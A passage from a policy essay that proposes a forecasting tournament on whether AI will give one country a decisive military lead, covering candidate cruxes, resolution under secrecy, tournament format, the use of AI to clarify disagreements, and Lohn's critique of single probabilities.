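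One solution is a vote by a panel of retired officers and military historians, with each camp nominating half the members. The ultimate question, U, would resolve as yes if at least two-thirds of the panel agreed in January 2036 that AI had given one country a military lead that its rival could not offset. The fixed threshold would avoid the confusion that arose over LEAP's scenario question. However, the panel would probably be guessing about a war that had never happened, so the vote would be a more reliable way to resolve the forecast than to establish whether such a lead existed.

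### Eight candidate cruxes

Because U would not resolve for nine years, the tournament would rely mainly on cruxes, which are earlier events whose outcomes would change someone's forecast of U. The military cruxes in the 2023 collaboration were mostly about whether wars would break out, while the ones proposed here are about what armed forces do with AI. The thresholds are only starting points for the two camps to negotiate.

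| Crux | Public source | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, will the Pentagon have delivered 10,000 uncrewed weapons that can finish an attack after losing contact with their operators? | Pentagon statements and congressional auditors' reports | The weapons may sit in storage, and the numbers may be secret |
| Will the defense authorization act for fiscal 2029 allot at least twice as much to autonomous systems as the act for fiscal 2026? | The funding tables in the two acts | Officials can relabel programs, and Congress may not provide the money it authorizes |
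| By the end of 2029, will the Pentagon's operational testing office judge a weapon that selects its own targets effective under jamming? | The office's annual report | The result may appear only in a restricted edition |
| At the end of 2027, will Pentagon policy let units field weapons that select human targets without a review by senior officials? | The text of Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons | Permission is not use |
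| By the end of 2028, will United Nations investigators report 100 strikes in one war by weapons that chose their targets without human approval? | The investigators' published reports | Wreckage rarely shows whether a person approved the strike |
| By the end of 2029, will a published wargame with randomly assigned teams show that planners with AI beat planners without it? | The wargame report | Sponsors may publish only favorable results, and a game is not a war |
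| Will the Pentagon's 2028 report on China's military conclude that Chinese combat units routinely use AI to choose targets? | The annual report to Congress | It is one rival's judgment of another |
| By the end of 2030, will the head of US Strategic Command tell Congress that new sensing methods have made missile submarines easier to find? | Public testimony | The commander has every reason to deny it |

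The budget question is the easiest to settle. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* already includes a similar one, about the Space Force's budget in the 2026 act. Budgets are a better guide than strategy documents. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of moving imperfectly, but according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*, the budget did not reflect that priority. The organisers would have to list the relevant budget lines beforehand, or relabelling spending could change the answer.

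A June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, so the question about the directive's rules could resolve early. The result would probably change defense analysts' views least, since they already know how often a military doesn't use what it is allowed to use.

Evidence from combat would probably shift opinion most, but it is hard to check. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a press investigation into a proposed trade of Russian combat data for Chinese AI. The claim that a Russian drone had already benefited came from the intelligence service of Ukraine, a party to the war.

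Wargames are about the best public evidence available on AI in military planning. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a NATO game about Arctic defense that used AI to model an adversary. NSI found that the AI could make a state behave too rationally and understate the role of its leaders' psychology and its political volatility. That finding is useful to people building such models, but a crux about planning needs a comparison between teams with AI and teams without it.

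Of the eight questions, only the submarine one is mainly about the effect of AI after armed forces adopt it. Most of the others are about adoption, where the imaginary researcher and analyst disagree most. A major war would upset many of these forecasts, so participants should forecast each adoption question twice, once assuming a war between major powers before the deadline and once assuming none.

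### How much the cruxes could settle

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) describes a good crux as specific, resolvable and informative enough to change beliefs about the ultimate question. Its example of a bad crux is whether the US economy will "show signs of weakness". The military equivalent would be whether the Pentagon will embrace AI.

Value of information here means how much the answer to a question is expected to reduce a forecaster's entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero at certainty. The fielding milestone in the example is worth about 8% of perfect knowledge to the analyst and 4.5% to the researcher. Both figures are slightly below those for participants' own best cruxes in 2023.

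A set of eight cruxes does better. Suppose the researcher gives each a 55% chance and the analyst gives each 30%, the same chances they would give the milestone. If five resolve as yes, the results favor the researcher's view by about 5.5 to 1. If only two do, they favor the analyst's by about 4 to 1. Three or four would leave the matter nearly even. These odds assume the eight answers are independent, but they would not be, because one war or one budget crisis could decide several of them. If the results were lopsided, the tournament could probably show by 2030 which camp better understood how armed forces adopt AI. It would show much less about whether adoption upends the military balance.

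The participants could probably write better questions than these. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) drew 75 questions about AI risk from structured interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. A military version should interview equal numbers from the two camps, so that neither could later complain that the questions missed the point. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends that officials help write forecasting questions too. That might prevent a complaint made about the classified prediction market, that its forecasts didn't bear on any decision.

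### Secret and disputed evidence

In 2022, professional forecasters from Metaculus estimated for the Institute for Security and Technology how likely the United States and China were to build neural networks into their nuclear command systems by 2028. The question would be settled by public reporting up to 2038, allowing ten years for secrets to emerge. The median forecast was 20% for the United States and 15% for China.

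Secrecy led one forecaster to give China half the United States' chance of a yes on such a question, despite thinking China more likely to do it. The forecaster gave the United States a 60% chance of doing it and a 35% chance that the public would find out if it did, which multiply to 21%. For China the figures were 70% and 15%, or about 10%.

A resolution of no would also be weak evidence that the event hadn't happened. If nothing had emerged about China by 2038, that forecaster should still think there was a 66% chance it had happened (0.7 × 0.85 ÷ 0.895), down only slightly from 70%. A tournament should always ask separately whether something will happen and whether the public will learn of it.

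Judges with security clearances could settle some questions that depend on secret evidence. Each camp would choose one judge, and those two would choose a third. The judges would look at whatever evidence their governments allowed and answer only "yes", "no" or "cannot say", and participants would forecast that verdict. Outsiders couldn't check it. On the most sensitive subjects, even a "yes" might reveal a secret, so the judges would often have to answer "cannot say". The organisers should leave those questions unscored and publish how many there were.

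Disputes over what the public evidence shows are probably more common. The same forecasters debated at length how to count the 2020 clash between Indian and Chinese troops in the Galwan Valley, because public information did not establish where it happened or whether China had crossed the line of control. The judges could settle such disputes too. They should rule on a few past cases before the first forecast so that participants know how the judges interpret the rules.

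### The format

About sixty people would be enough for a first attempt: twenty defense analysts, twenty AI-risk researchers, and twenty others, including superforecasters and people who fit neither camp. Recruiting them would be hard. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote the survey, says in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026) that the institute has found national security practitioners very difficult to reach. The survey's organisers sent 350 invitations to get 111 responses, even though the questionnaire took under an hour and paid $150. At that rate, sixty participants would take about 190 invitations, and a project lasting years would surely need more.

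A smaller pilot could copy the workshop that Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran for *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, on whether the US government would lead a project to build advanced AI. Six professional forecasters and five policy experts saw data on comparable past innovations, then followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate).

Before the debate, participants would read a short briefing on overconfidence, so that nobody later mistook its effect for persuasion. Then, working alone, they would forecast U, the steps leading to it, and U conditional on each answer to each crux. Software could immediately flag forecasts that contradict each other, such as an overall forecast that falls outside the range between the two conditional ones.

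**Perspective-taking tests.** In 2023, participants listed the other side's best arguments, but this tournament would need a harder test. Each researcher would write the case for slow adoption as a defense analyst would. The organisers would mix these essays with real ones by analysts, and other analysts would try to pick out the imitations. Analysts would likewise write the case for rapid change, and researchers would try to spot their imitations. Everyone would also predict the other camp's median answer at each step. An analyst who thinks researchers put adoption at 95%, when they put it at 70%, is arguing against a view they don't hold. The organisers could score these tests the same day, which is useful because the project's main question takes nine years to resolve.

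Isch and colleagues surveyed scientists, many of whom recommended a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust. Some arbiters had paused heated meetings or negotiated with each side in separate email threads, and one had analyzed the data without knowing which condition was which. The scientists also recommended writing an agreement beforehand, "almost as a contract", and including junior researchers, who have less invested in existing theories.

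The agreement matters because people tend to interpret results in their own favor. None of the 29 scientists reported that the results had supported the opponent's view more than their own, and five complained that the opponent had not changed enough. Before anyone knows the answers, a military tournament's agreement should record which answers would support each side and by how much.

The organisers could randomly assign half of the participants to start moderated discussions immediately and the other half to start six months later, to separate the effect of argument from the effect of events. With sixty participants, this would detect only a large difference. Each pair should discuss one crux until they can explain why their conditional forecasts differ.

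**Repeat rounds.** The same people would forecast again every six months until 2030, and also soon after any crux resolved. The rounds after a crux resolved would be more valuable, because they would test whether people change their minds as they said they would. The biosecurity forecasts suggest that they may not. If the imaginary analyst had said they would move from 3% to 6% once the capability arrived, but then stayed at 3%, a moderator would ask why. The analyst might have learned something else, or might never have taken the hypothetical question seriously. The other camp would learn more from either answer than from another round of essays.

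### Help from AI

In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used large language models to help resolve a dispute between two groups of researchers. People overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture of many faces. The groups disagreed about whether the overestimate is larger when those faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the viewer's own community.

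The models extracted and organized the competing claims, and the team used them to find the central disagreements and draft experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments, which varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities. People overestimated more when the group was also a minority where they lived. After both camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

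Mellers and colleagues did not compare their AI-assisted adversarial collaboration with one that didn't use AI, so nobody knows how much the models contributed. The camps converged after seeing new data, which also changed the forecasts in the laboratory trial. A tournament on military AI could not run an experiment that settles the dispute, but it could use the earlier part of the method, in which a model helps clarify the disagreement. A model could sort hundreds of essays by whether each claim concerns capability, adoption or effect, and show where two authors use the word "decisive" differently.

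The researchers also suggest that AI can serve as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. That may be less true in a tournament on military AI, where participants might reasonably doubt that a company's model was neutral. AI companies sell to the Pentagon, and Anthropic's contract talks with it broke down in 2026 over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Participants could ask for models from several companies or check the sorting themselves.

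AI moderators have a different limitation. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* describes the Habermas Machine, an AI system that turns individual opinions into a group statement and revises it after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to human-written ones 56% of the time. Its statements were clearer and presented the majority's position better, but did not differ significantly in how they included the minority's. A tournament needs a precise statement of the disagreement more than a statement most people can accept.

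AI has been less successful at inventing cruxes. Dai and colleagues asked eight models to propose one for each of 293 prediction market questions, then measured how far the market's price moved when the crux resolved. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline of price moves at random moments. But scores closely tracked general ability, and the strongest models tested, such as GPT-5.4, are now out of date, so current ones may do better.

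Another model labeled how each crux had resolved, and its yes-or-no answer was right in 96.9% of the cases that people checked. At that rate, it would have about a one in five chance of getting at least one of eight cruxes wrong. Military questions are probably harder than the average question on a prediction market, so a person should check every answer.

### Whether one probability can express ignorance

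The forecasts in this design are all probabilities. In the CSET paper *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) objects that a single probability combines randomness with ignorance. In the paper's example of a partly seen die, the randomness is in which face comes up, and the ignorance is about what is on the faces.

Lohn proposes dividing a person's judgment into three parts that add up to one: the strength of the evidence that something will happen, the strength of the evidence that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first part, and plausibility is the first part plus ignorance. Probability, in this scheme, is the evidence for divided by the total evidence for and against.

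The imaginary researcher and analyst gave adoption a 70% and a 20% chance. Those numbers could come from the following judgments.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 7% | 97% | 70% |
| Analyst | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 15% | 40% | 20% |

The researcher puts the probability of adoption at 70% and the analyst puts it at 20%, even though the analyst sees twice as much evidence for adoption. They disagree mainly about the evidence against it, which the probabilities alone don't show. The analyst treats the Army's slow record with older technology as strong evidence about AI, and the researcher thinks it has almost no bearing.

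The objection about what a single number leaves out is correct, but belief and plausibility can't replace probability in a tournament. The researcher's belief and plausibility run from 7% to 97%, a range that fits either outcome, so it is unclear how a scoring rule could reward or penalize it. The Brier score works because a forecaster has to give one number.

Combining several people's judgments is also awkward. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both experts attribute the rest to ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If both count the rest as evidence against a catastrophe, their combined belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and varied results, and that belief and plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable.

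Forecasters can already express much of this ignorance through conditional forecasts, which organisers can score. Suppose two people both give adoption a 20% chance. One knows the subject well and expects to stay between 15% and 25% however the next crux resolves. The other knows little, and sees a one-third chance of moving to 50% and a two-thirds chance of falling to 5%, which also averages 20%. The second person expects to learn far more from the crux, even though their current forecasts are the same.

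Lohn would still ask for probabilities, but recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A tournament should ask both questions at each step, leave the answers unscored, and give them to the moderators. With the judgments in the table, a moderator would know to start with the Army's record rather than the latest AI model.
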